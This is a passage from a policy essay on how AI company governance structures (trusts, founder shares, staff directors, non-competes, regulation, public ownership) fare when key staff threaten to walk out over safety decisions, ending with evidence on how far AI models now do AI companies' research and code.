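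The size of those majorities is crucial, and Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had not disclosed it. loops found no override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. The listing has made these details more important. If the agreement counts votes as they are now counted on general stockholder matters, the founders' 50.1% lets them block any override. If it counts shares equally, the seven founders could block an override only if it required more than about 90% of the shares, since they own roughly a tenth of the company, going by the holdings Lichtenberg reports.

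In the Larkfield case, stockholders would probably need more than a week to organise an override, and the rival's offer would have expired by then. But the directors might give in sooner if they expected an override. Fried and Reiter think investors are most likely to use the power when they believe the directors are acting unreasonably and expect the public to agree. Eighty threats to resign would help investors make that case. The override therefore gives staff a second way to win, by frightening investors who can overrule the directors. OpenAI's staff did not have that option in 2023.

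### Founders with special votes

Anthropic combines its trust with founder control. Many technology companies now give founders extra votes through a special class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The Anthropic founders' special share also lets them fill the three board seats that the trust does not. The company cannot dilute the share by issuing new stock. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of public stockholders. The share lapses once the founders' jointly owned holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so stockholders will be able to replace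 only about a third of the board each year.

Suppose Larkfield has no trust, and one founder holds 50.1% of the votes. The staff's letter may frighten every other stockholder, but they cannot vote her out, so she can refuse to concede for as long as she likes. Her special votes cannot stop employees from leaving, however. A week later, eighty people start work at the rival, and she still controls the company, but it no longer has the staff to test its model.

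A founder may have the loyalty of the staff, which is more useful than votes against a walkout. If Larkfield's founder is as popular as Altman was in 2023, she may persuade half of the eighty to stay. But she cannot write her popularity into the charter or pass it on to a successor.

Anthropic's founders could not use their votes to settle a conflict like OpenAI's. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, the founders could not vote those directors out, because only the trust elects them. The founders would have three of the seven board seats and, like Altman, the support of any staff willing to leave. They would also have a reason to stay and contest the dismissal, since their special share would lapse if too many of them gave up their place in the holding company.

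### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of mission guardians worry that they will do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, and may harm investors and the mission at the same time. They call this combined harm "double trouble", and their main example is an ice cream company. Guardians answer only to themselves, and a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward them for achieving it.

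When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that the brand would have its own board. The independent directors chose their own successors and were responsible for protecting the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about twenty years.

In July 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. The directors said selling there was inconsistent with the brand's social mission. Several American states then sold their Unilever securities, and both sides went to court. Unilever's market value fell by billions of dollars during the dispute. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the opposite of what they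 wanted.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible to continue. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the owner's code of conduct, and the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge both changes. (Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

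According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety and nearly wiped out the investors' stakes. After Altman returned, safety-minded researchers including Sutskever and Murati left to start competing companies.

The evidence that OpenAI's directors damaged their own mission is weaker than it is for Ben & Jerry's. Altman would have been chief executive even if they had done nothing, so the damage consists mainly of the later departures. Sutskever and Murati may have had other reasons to leave.

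The boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both had formal authority over their companies' missions, but other people controlled what the work needed. OpenAI's board lost to staff who could continue their work at Microsoft. Ben & Jerry's board lost because Unilever controlled the operations and could supply the licensee without the board. Limits on staff power would not have saved the Ben & Jerry's board, because the staff there did not revolt.

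Guardians can also control large companies without much conflict. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate company Hershey and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and spends its share of the profits mainly on research and other good causes. Fried and Reiter argue that these cases should not reassure investors in OpenAI, because both bodies depend on their company's profits. For the same reason, neither case shows whether guardians could defend a costly mission against the company's staff.

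Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that guardians at one or two AI companies would do little good, because rivals without guardians would rush to pursue whatever those companies gave up.

### Guardians who give in

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, worried about the opposite problem in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power.

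*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, argues that investors, business partners and entrepreneurs can influence a company informally because they control money, computing power or knowledge that it needs. Directors who want what is best for the public may still yield if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss also points out that outside directors usually know less about the technology than insiders do. Larkfield's eighty engineers might be right that the tests are useless, but the directors might find it hard to tell whether the objection is sound or self-interested.

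Fried and Reiter accept part of this criticism. They think OpenAI's present guardians may hesitate to hold back a project because important engineers could take it to another company or start their own. They write that the guardians learned this "the hard way" in 2023.

OpenAI's board acted without knowing how the staff would react, and it retreated within five days. A board that has learned from this may never act at all. If Larkfield's directors expect a walkout, they may quietly decide not to order the tests, even if no employee has threatened to leave. The lack of another revolt at OpenAI since 2023 is therefore poor evidence that its directors feel free to oppose the staff.

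### Directors elected by staff

If staff can force a decision by leaving, a company might give them a formal say so that they have less reason to leave. Several European countries require some companies to give employees board seats. Danish law entitles Novo Nordisk's employees to half as many board seats as the shareholders fill. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give staff half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side can ultimately choose the chair, who has an extra vote to break ties.

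Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a smaller staff share in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations had to give employees a third of board seats. A reform then exempted new companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept the rule for existing ones. The researchers compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change. Staff directors made no measurable difference to wages, and companies that had them invested more in buildings and equipment. The researchers found no sign that employees had used their seats to take money from investors.

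*Voice at Work* (2021), by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, bears more directly on walkouts. It studies Finland, which in 1991 gave employees a right to representation in the leadership of companies with at least 150 staff. The paper found no effect on how many people chose to leave, although Hirschman's theory predicts that employees with more voice are less likely to quit. Interviews and surveys suggested that representatives helped managers and staff share information but did little to increase the staff's power.

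Both studies cover ordinary companies and individual careers, so they cannot show what would happen if eighty colleagues held job offers from the same rival. But they suggest that a minority of board seats gives staff too little power to change whether people stay.

Suppose staff elect two of Larkfield's seven directors. Those two could warn the board before Monday that the engineers will revolt, and they could explain to their colleagues the reasons for the tests. This might produce a compromise. But if the other five insist on the tests, the staff directors lose the vote, and the eighty can still leave.

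Staff seats might even make it easier for employees to leave together. During an election campaign, employees learn how many colleagues share their views, and in the threshold model people want to know this before they sign. A staff director who has just lost a board vote would also be an obvious person to organise the letter.

Anthropic has given its staff a much narrower vote. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters and no right to profits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one such matter, which concerns the "designated" director among the trust's four. If the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee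 vote.

The founders elect three directors, and the trust can freely choose three. The designated director has the deciding vote, which may explain why Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

Staff can vote only if the nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president and co-founder Daniela Amodei, first rejects the trust's decision. They also cannot use the procedure to remove a director whom the trust wants to keep. The vote would matter if the designated director sided with staff during a walkout and the trust tried to bring in someone firmer. The committee could then let staff decide, and they could keep their ally on the board without help from a rival employer.

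### When staff own the company

Employees can also have formal power as owners. In 1994 staff at United Airlines accepted lower pay in return for 55% of the parent company's shares and three of its twelve board seats. In the summer of 2000, during talks over a new contract, many pilots refused to work overtime even though they owned shares and had a seat on the board. The airline cancelled thousands of flights, and the pilots won a large pay rise.

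If employees controlled most of the votes, Larkfield's eighty could replace the directors and would have no need to leave. Staff control can therefore prevent a walkout by the majority, but only by letting the majority overturn any decision it opposes.

Partnerships, in which the leading staff own the firm and share its profits, may be even more fragile. Large law firms such as Dewey & LeBoeuf have gone from apparent health to liquidation within months, and almost none has survived bankruptcy. In *Why Law Firms Collapse* (2020), John Morley, a Yale law professor who also helped design Anthropic's trust, argues that partner ownership is part of the reason. When a partner leaves, the remaining partners bear the loss. Some of them then leave too, which cuts profits further, and the departures can build like a bank run.

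For example, suppose a firm has 100 partners who each bring in $1.3 million a year, and fixed costs of $30 million a year in rent and debt payments. With *n* partners left, each takes home 1.3 − 30/*n* million dollars, which is $1 million when all 100 are there.

Suppose every partner could earn $950,000 elsewhere. At first, nobody has a financial reason to leave. If 14 partners leave for some other reason, the remaining 86 still make slightly more than $950,000 each. If one more leaves, the other 85 make about $947,000 each and would all earn more elsewhere. Each further departure makes staying less attractive.

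When staff walk out of a company owned by outside investors, the investors bear most of the loss at first, and the remaining employees still get their full salaries. An employee who dislikes the departures can therefore wait rather than leave too. A company that became a partnership to win its staff's loyalty would lose this protection.

AI companies that pay staff in shares fall between the two. Salaries stay the same when colleagues leave, but everyone's shares may lose value. Large fixed costs, such as long leases on computers, add to the danger. A company with a lot of cash has more time to recover than a law firm that pays out most of its profits every year.

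### The structures compared

The table applies the Larkfield case to each structure. In every row, the eighty want to sell the model now and the directors want to test it first.

| Structure | Who can replace the directors | Who can concede | What Larkfield has if nobody concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | The directors or their replacements | The model, computers and twenty researchers |
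| Nonprofit parent, as at OpenAI since 2025 | The nonprofit, and other stockholders to a small extent | The directors, though a safety committee can still block the sale | The same |
| Trust and founders, as at Anthropic | The trust for four seats and the founders for three | The directors or their replacements, perhaps after an investor override | The same |
| One controlling founder | The founder | The founder | The same, plus anyone who stays out of loyalty to the founder |
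| A minority of staff directors | Stockholders for most seats and staff for the rest | The directors or their replacements | The same |
| Partnership | The partners | A majority of the partners | The same at first, but each departure gives others a reason to leave |

The structures differ a great deal in who can concede, but hardly at all in what the company can do after a walkout. To withstand the eighty, Larkfield's directors have to start improving what is in the last column before they announce the tests.

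### What a board can prepare

The directors could begin by working out how many people they need. Suppose forty researchers could complete the tests and twenty are likely to stay anyway. The directors then have to keep only twenty of the eighty, and outside testing firms might reduce that number further. The board can concentrate on persuading the people who know how to run the tests.

Larkfield's board also needs reasons it can share on the first day. OpenAI's directors gave almost none in 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review later found a breakdown in trust. That is a serious reason to dismiss someone, but employees cannot easily check it. Larkfield's board could publish the early results that worried it, the tests it wants and the conditions for ending those tests early. Lawyers would need to approve the text beforehand, because they may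 take days to agree on a sentence once a dispute has begun.

Murati and Sutskever signed the staff's letter despite good reasons not to, but a board does not need to persuade everyone. In the threshold model, a letter can stop at 50 names because a few undecided people hold back, and an early explanation from the board is most likely to persuade those people.

A board that intends to dismiss a chief executive needs a successor who has seen the evidence, agrees with the decision and has already accepted the job. Murati had only an evening's notice and soon sided with Altman, and Shear was an outsider facing a staff already in revolt. The best candidate is usually a senior colleague whom the staff trust. That person is also the most likely to warn the chief executive, so the board has to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of having nobody to take over.

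Decisions about policy need less secrecy. Larkfield's directors could discuss the tests with the engineers for weeks before ordering them. They might learn that three months would be enough, or that one of the tests measures nothing useful. They would also find out who objects to the tests themselves and who is mainly worried about the share price. The second group might stay if the company guaranteed the value of their shares. Early discussion gives opponents more time to organise and look for other jobs, but a board that surprises its staff may face the same opposition and know less about what would satisfy it.

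Business partners need an explanation too. If OpenAI's directors had called Nadella to share their evidence and name a successor the staff would accept, he might have waited longer before preparing to hire the staff at Microsoft. Larkfield could also ask its computing suppliers to promise in writing to continue service whoever runs the company, but it can do little about a rival with which it has no contract.

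Finally, the directors should decide which part of their order matters most. If they mainly want to prevent the sale of an untested model, they can limit access to its weights and require it to pass testing before any release. That rule would still hold after a walkout, although the eighty might build something similar at the rival. Larkfield would have to hire and train new testers while earning nothing from the model. Before Monday, the directors need to know how many months the company's cash would last.

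## Restraints on leaving, and what the state can add

Larkfield's directors can prepare for a walkout, but no charter or trust gives them power over the eighty engineers who want to leave. An employment contract might, if Larkfield had each engineer promise on joining not to work for a rival for a year after leaving.

A promise not to join a rival is a borderline case for the claim that only a state-backed legal structure can withstand a company's key staff acting together. Larkfield chooses its contracts, as it does its charter, but the promise binds employees only as far as courts will enforce it under public law. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, allows very little enforcement.

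### California and the rest of the United States

*CA Bus & Prof Code § 16600* (2024) voids any non-compete in an employment contract, "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions, such as for the sale of a business.

Companies cannot avoid this by having staff sign in another state, because the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) makes a void clause unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue for damages and legal fees.

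A ban on recruiting former colleagues would hinder joint exits more directly, because the first people to leave often bring others. California's courts allowed such bans for about thirty years. In 2018 an appeal court refused to enforce one against recruiters of travelling nurses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Appellate Court's Expansive Opinion Creates Doubt Over Employee Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2018) notes that the judges doubted whether any such ban was still valid but did not settle the question. Crowell & Moring's *A Nail in the Coffin* describes a later case, brought by the self-driving-car company WeRide, in which a federal judge in San Jose held the ban void.

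Employers can still use money to discourage workers from leaving. Since January 2026, California has barred most contract terms that make workers repay their employer when they leave, but Mondaq's *California reshapes stay-or-pay contracts* explains that the state still allows such terms for sign-on and retention bonuses under certain conditions.

The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued one in April 2024, but a court in Texas blocked it that August. The commissioners voted 3–1 in September 2025 to drop their appeal (Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*) and removed the rule from the federal regulations in February 2026 (PolicyRisk's *FTC Scraps Non-Compete Ban* (2026)). The FTC now pursues individual employers (McDermott's *The FTC's strategy on noncompetes*).

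In most other states, an AI company can therefore still use non-competes, within any limits the state sets. But its staff may be able to escape them by taking a job in California, whose legislature says the state's policy overrides other states' laws when someone seeks work there.

### Britain and Google DeepMind

British courts will enforce a non-compete only if the employer shows it is reasonable. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) puts the typical length at about six months and says courts would accept more than twelve only in exceptional circumstances. Many workers obey clauses that a court would probably reject, because the loser generally pays the other side's legal costs.

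Someone on garden leave, by contrast, is still an employee and owes the company loyalty until the notice period ends.

Google DeepMind has used both noncompete clauses and garden leave. Former employees told Business Insider that people working on Gemini often faced six-month restrictions and senior researchers year-long ones, and some of them spent the time on garden leave (TechSpot's *Former DeepMind director slams noncompete clauses*). Google defended the terms as standard (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025)).

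The terms have not stopped people from leaving. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) includes high-profile departures among the laboratory's troubles that year. But the best-known person to leave, Jeff Dean, worked in California, so his departure doesn't show how well British contracts restrain employees.

Britain may soon weaken these restraints. In September 2026, 22 founders and executives asked ministers in a letter to curb non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). Former DeepMind staff founded Inherent Labs, the start-up that published the letter (Сизов 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). On 9 October the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised to legislate but did not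 say how (Crane 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The Budget later that month made little clearer (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*).

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), favours banning non-competes below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it. Most AI researchers probably earn more than any likely threshold, so their employers could still bind them with non-competes, perhaps for three months. If ministers banned non-competes altogether but left notice periods unchanged, employers would probably use more garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) argues in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*.

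### What a twelve-month restraint would cost

Suppose Larkfield is in London and its contracts bar the eighty engineers from joining a rival for twelve months after they resign. As before, together they earn $45 million a year at Larkfield and could earn $70 million at the rival. Larkfield makes $55 million a year with them and $30 million without them.

If developers replace their models every few months, engineers who spend a year at home lose more than a year's pay. Suppose $40 million of the rival's $70 million pays for up-to-date knowledge, which loses half its value every six months, and the other $30 million pays for general skill. After a year, the knowledge is worth $10 million, so the rival will pay the engineers only $40 million in total. The table shows the totals for the first two years.

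| | Engineers receive | Larkfield makes |
|---|---|---|
| They stay | $90 million | $110 million |
| They leave, with no restraint | $140 million | $60 million |
| They leave, with an unpaid non-compete | $40 million | $60 million |
| They leave, with garden leave on full pay | $85 million | $15 million |

With an unpaid non-compete, the engineers would lose $50 million by leaving, and the board could reasonably doubt they would go. Garden leave would reduce their loss to $5 million, which the rival could easily make up, and Larkfield would pay them $45 million while they did no work.

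Larkfield could waive the leave and save that money, so the engineers may doubt that it would enforce the restraint. Enforcement would make sense only if keeping them from the rival for a year was worth more than $45 million to Larkfield, a benefit that the table leaves out. It could easily be worth that much to a company with a secret lead over its competitors, but it may not be if those competitors will catch up within months.

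How long a restraint needs to last depends on the board's decision. Larkfield's six months of tests could be over before the engineers were free to start at the rival, so leaving would not get them a faster launch. If the board had instead dismissed a popular chief executive, a year's wait would only delay employees who wanted to join that executive at another company.

### Whether staff could get around it

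A commenter on the EA Forum suggested basing AI companies where non-competes are legal. huw replied that employees probably wouldn't work there in the first place, or would move to a competitor.

DeepMind built a leading laboratory in London under such terms, which is evidence against the first part of this reply. Its recruits may not have thought much about the terms, however. The Department for Business and Trade reports that a substantial number of British employees with non-competes did not know about them before signing, and that few of those who knew negotiated. AI researchers are probably better informed now. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, has publicly advised people not to sign these contracts (Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*).

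Restraints on leaving are harder for an established company to impose. To move its research to London and bind its current staff, OpenAI would have to ask them to relocate and sign new contracts. If the staff were united, they could refuse, and the request would reveal that the board was preparing for a conflict with them.

huw thought that a norm of garden leave across the industry might apply some pressure, but that staff could skip the leave and let their new employer pay the legal bill. That would work if the old company could claim only money. Microsoft faced an estimated $25 billion cost for hiring OpenAI's staff in 2023, so lawyers' fees would hardly have put it off.

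A British court can also order someone not to start the new job, and anyone who disobeys risks a fine or prison. In Evening Standard v Henderson (1987), a newspaper's production manager had to give a year's notice but tried to leave for a rival after two months. The Court of Appeal barred him from working for the rival during his notice, because his employer had promised to keep paying him. A new employer cannot remove such an order by paying money. But the old company has to ask for the order, and a board that is negotiating with 97% of its staff may agree to drop its lawsuits as part of the settlement.

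These restraints also apply to people who leave because they want more caution. If OpenAI could have enforced a one-year non-compete in December 2020, the Amodeis would have had to wait a year before starting Anthropic. Garden leave can delay a public warning, because people on it are still employees and have less freedom to criticise the company. IBTimes UK reported that DeepMind staff warned that the company's lifetime non-disparagement clause could also silence concerns about AI safety.

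### Lawsuits over trade secrets

Even in California, a company can sue people who take or misuse its trade secrets, which are valuable information it keeps confidential, such as unreleased code. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of those employees (the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*).

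xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. In June Lin dismissed that too, this time for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she also found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential.

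The engineer, Li, ran a greater risk than the new employer, because xAI sued him separately and he also faced a criminal case. According to Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, prosecutors could use whatever he told the civil court. If he stayed silent, she said, xAI could ask that court to hold that against him.

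Trade-secret law therefore strongly discourages departing staff from taking files, but does much less to discourage them from leaving. A team breaks no rule if it leaves with only its skills and memory and its new employer asks for nothing confidential. Courts in some American states can block an employee from taking a new job on the theory that they would inevitably use the old company's secrets in it, but California's courts have rejected that theory.

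### Agreements between employers

Instead of restraining its staff, a company could ask other employers not to hire them. Rivals that simply agree not to recruit each other's staff break American antitrust law. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle engineers' claims over such agreements.

Federal courts are more tolerant of a no-hire term when two companies need it to protect a genuine joint project. OpenAI might have asked Microsoft for one in their partnership. In November 2023 it could have been more useful than a non-compete, because it would have ruled out Microsoft, the only employer offering to hire everyone.

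Such a term would now be riskier in California. Since January 2024, section 16600 has also covered contracts to which the restrained worker is not a party. An engineer could argue that a promise between OpenAI and Microsoft was void because it restrained her from taking a job.

AI companies might also all adopt long garden leave, as huw imagined. Koopman reports that the British founders' letter calls labour mobility a "classic collective action problem", because companies are reluctant to drop their restraints while competitors keep theirs. Long garden leave could therefore last once most companies had adopted it. But if the companies agreed on it openly, they would risk antitrust claims, and each would be tempted to exempt the researchers it most wanted to recruit.

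### Courts will not order people to work

None of these measures can make anyone do the work. In the leading English case, Lumley v Wagner (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London and nowhere else, and then accepted a better offer from a competitor. The court barred her from singing for the competitor, but the judge acknowledged that he could not make her sing for Lumley, and she sang for neither that season.

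A British statute now forbids courts from ordering an employee to work. American courts also refuse to do so, because a judge would have to supervise people who no longer trusted each other and could hardly tell whether the employee was doing her best. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, sets a further limit. In Bailey v. Alabama (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect punished workers for quitting before they had repaid an advance.

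California does allow something like the order against Wagner. If someone with exceptional skills signs a fixed-term contract, a court can sometimes stop them from working elsewhere until the contract ends, for up to seven years. The rule is best known from film and music. An AI company could try to use it against a few star researchers, but most American technology workers have no fixed term and can leave at any time.

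If the eighty left, Larkfield would not have enough people to run the tests, even under the strictest contract. The contract could keep a dangerous model off the market for a while, because the eighty could not rebuild it for the rival until the year was over. But if the board wants the tests done, the restraint is useful only as a threat that keeps people from leaving.

A government can go further than an employer by conscripting people or letting officials order them to work, as Finland's parliament did with nurses in 2007. It can also close off other jobs, but it cannot compel the kind of effort that AI research needs. An official can check whether a nurse is on the ward and whether her patients are getting their medicine, but would find it much harder to tell whether a researcher who has had no good ideas this month is stuck or quietly refusing.

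### Supervising the organisation

Public officials already supervise the structure of one AI company, OpenAI. It began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, their states' chief law officers, oversee charities. OpenAI therefore needed both of them to accept its restructuring in October 2025.

They set conditions, including the nonprofit's continued control of the business and its safety committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of major changes to its governance and to stay in California.

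A promise to a public official is harder to abandon than a company's own policy. If OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the company abolished its safety committee, the directors could truthfully say they were not free to agree. Fried and Reiter observe that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 and found this difficult because both states regulate its nonprofit. By contrast, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can dismiss its guardians without anyone else's approval.

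The conditions apply only to OpenAI and do not bind its employees or regulate AI development in general. Staff can escape them by moving to any other employer, even within the United States. OpenAI's promise to remain in California also keeps it where employees can most easily leave. The conditions would not have prevented the chief executive's reinstatement in 2023, because they leave directors free to make that decision.

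They restrict liberty very little. Employees keep the right to resign and to speak, and someone who thinks OpenAI is breaking its promises can complain to an official. Investors bear more of the burden, because they have little power to remove guardians who go too far.

This supervision would also be hard to extend to other companies. Anthropic has never been a charity, so the attorneys general had no similar opportunity to set terms for it. A legislature could require guardians at every company, but staff could still threaten to leave any company whose guardians were stricter than the rest.

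### Rules for every developer

A legislature could instead regulate the activity itself, for example by requiring every developer to test a new model for six months before selling it. Larkfield's engineers would then gain nothing by taking their skills to the rival, which would have to wait too, so they may as well stay and run the tests.

This comes closest to what huw had in mind. Unlike garden leave, the law lets the company keep both its decision and the people who can carry it out, because it removes their reason for leaving without forcing anyone to stay.

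However, the law protects only the precautions it requires. If Larkfield's board wants nine months of tests and the legal minimum is six, the rival can still offer the engineers a launch three months earlier. Legislators would have to predict which precautions will matter, and Fried and Reiter accept that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes so quickly.

A testing law would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023 either, because their dispute was about who should run the company. Financial regulators have some power over who runs a company. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can ban a person from senior jobs throughout the industry, and in 2023 it decided to ban Jes Staley, a former head of Barclays, over a misleading letter to the regulator. If an AI regulator had been able to ban Altman from leading any AI laboratory, he could not have taken the job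 at Microsoft. But Staley appealed, and a tribunal did not uphold his ban until 2025, while OpenAI's directors had five days. Banning individuals also restricts liberty far more than a testing rule does, and a government could use this power against executives who criticised it.

Staff could still get around a national rule by moving to a country without one. They would need visas, many advanced chips and an employer willing to pay for both, so eighty people could not do it in a week. Governments can also make the move less rewarding. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a team abroad would have to follow it to sell to European customers, though not to build a model for its own government.

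A state can even restrict the work its citizens do abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans without a licence from helping certain factories in China make advanced chips, and some who worked in the Chinese chip industry stopped work within days. Similar limits on AI work abroad would restrain people directly, and would force some to choose between their career and their citizenship.

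An industry-wide rule leaves staff free to ask for more caution than the law requires. But they cannot escape the law by changing employers, which may be a serious loss if the law is wrong. If the law required every developer to supply its models to the armed forces, engineers like those at Google who objected to the Pentagon contract could not move to a company that refused such work. They would have to do the work, find a job outside AI or emigrate.

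### Public ownership and emergency powers

If a government owned every leading laboratory, staff would have no domestic rival to join. The United States did something similar with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. The act also restricted nuclear information no matter who held it, so it bound people as well as the activity itself.

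Emergency powers usually bind companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company put orders for national defence ahead of its other work, but the act excludes employment contracts. A president could therefore order Larkfield to finish its tests before anything else, but the order would not oblige the eighty to come to work.

The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 shows how a public employer can withstand a strike better than a private one. About 13,000 controllers walked out, although the law forbids federal employees to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed more than 11,000. They had almost nowhere else in the country to use their skills, because the federal government ran the system. Supervisors, non-striking controllers and military staff kept a reduced service going while the government spent years training replacements.

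The government held out against its key staff, though it suffered heavy losses. It succeeded partly because the staff had no rival employer to join, and partly because it had other people who could already do the job. Nationalising AI laboratories would also leave staff with no rival to join, but the government would have replacements only if it had researchers of its own.

Staff could still go abroad. Foreign governments and companies would have good reason to recruit them, and a democracy does not normally stop its citizens from leaving. It can forbid them to reveal secrets or to work on certain projects elsewhere, and prosecute them for doing so if they come back. The threat of prosecution would deter people with families and homes in the country more than recent immigrants, who are common in AI research.

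Staff would also lose most of their power to object under public ownership. In July 1945 seventy scientists on the Manhattan Project, led by Leo Szilard, petitioned President Truman about the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Officials kept the petition secret, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing. Joseph Rotblat had left the project the previous year, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. He was free to go, but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why.

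Researchers in a nationalised AI laboratory could be in much the same position. Today a safety researcher who thinks her company is being reckless can resign, tell a journalist and join a competitor. If the government owned the laboratories and classified their work, she could still resign, but she might go to prison for explaining why, and the country would not have a more careful laboratory for her to join.

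## How far AI companies still depend on their staff

The American government outlasted the striking air traffic controllers in 1981 partly because it had other people to do their work. AI companies may soon have a substitute for their staff, because their models already write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. If the work could continue with the models and without key staff, a board could let those staff leave.

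### What the companies report

AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Anthropic put its own figure at over 80% in May 2026 and said each engineer was producing eight times as much as before (PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*).

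In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI produced most of the code. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, DeepMind counted a change as autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, and only 11.9% of changes met that standard.

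Even an "autonomous" change may have begun with an engineer asking for it. The other 88% of changes could include some where an engineer rewrote a core part of the system and others where an engineer typed three short corrections. The figure measures how often people take part, but not how much of the work they do.

DeepMind also reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI now helps DeepMind's researchers design new models, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own, and he said people would keep overseeing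 it (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

Kavukcuoglu spoke after DeepMind had released four models in five weeks, so he may have had newer evidence or may have been promoting the models. On either account, DeepMind's staff still direct the work.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a research group whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

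The estimate is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Many of the benchmarks use tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than deciding what to research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

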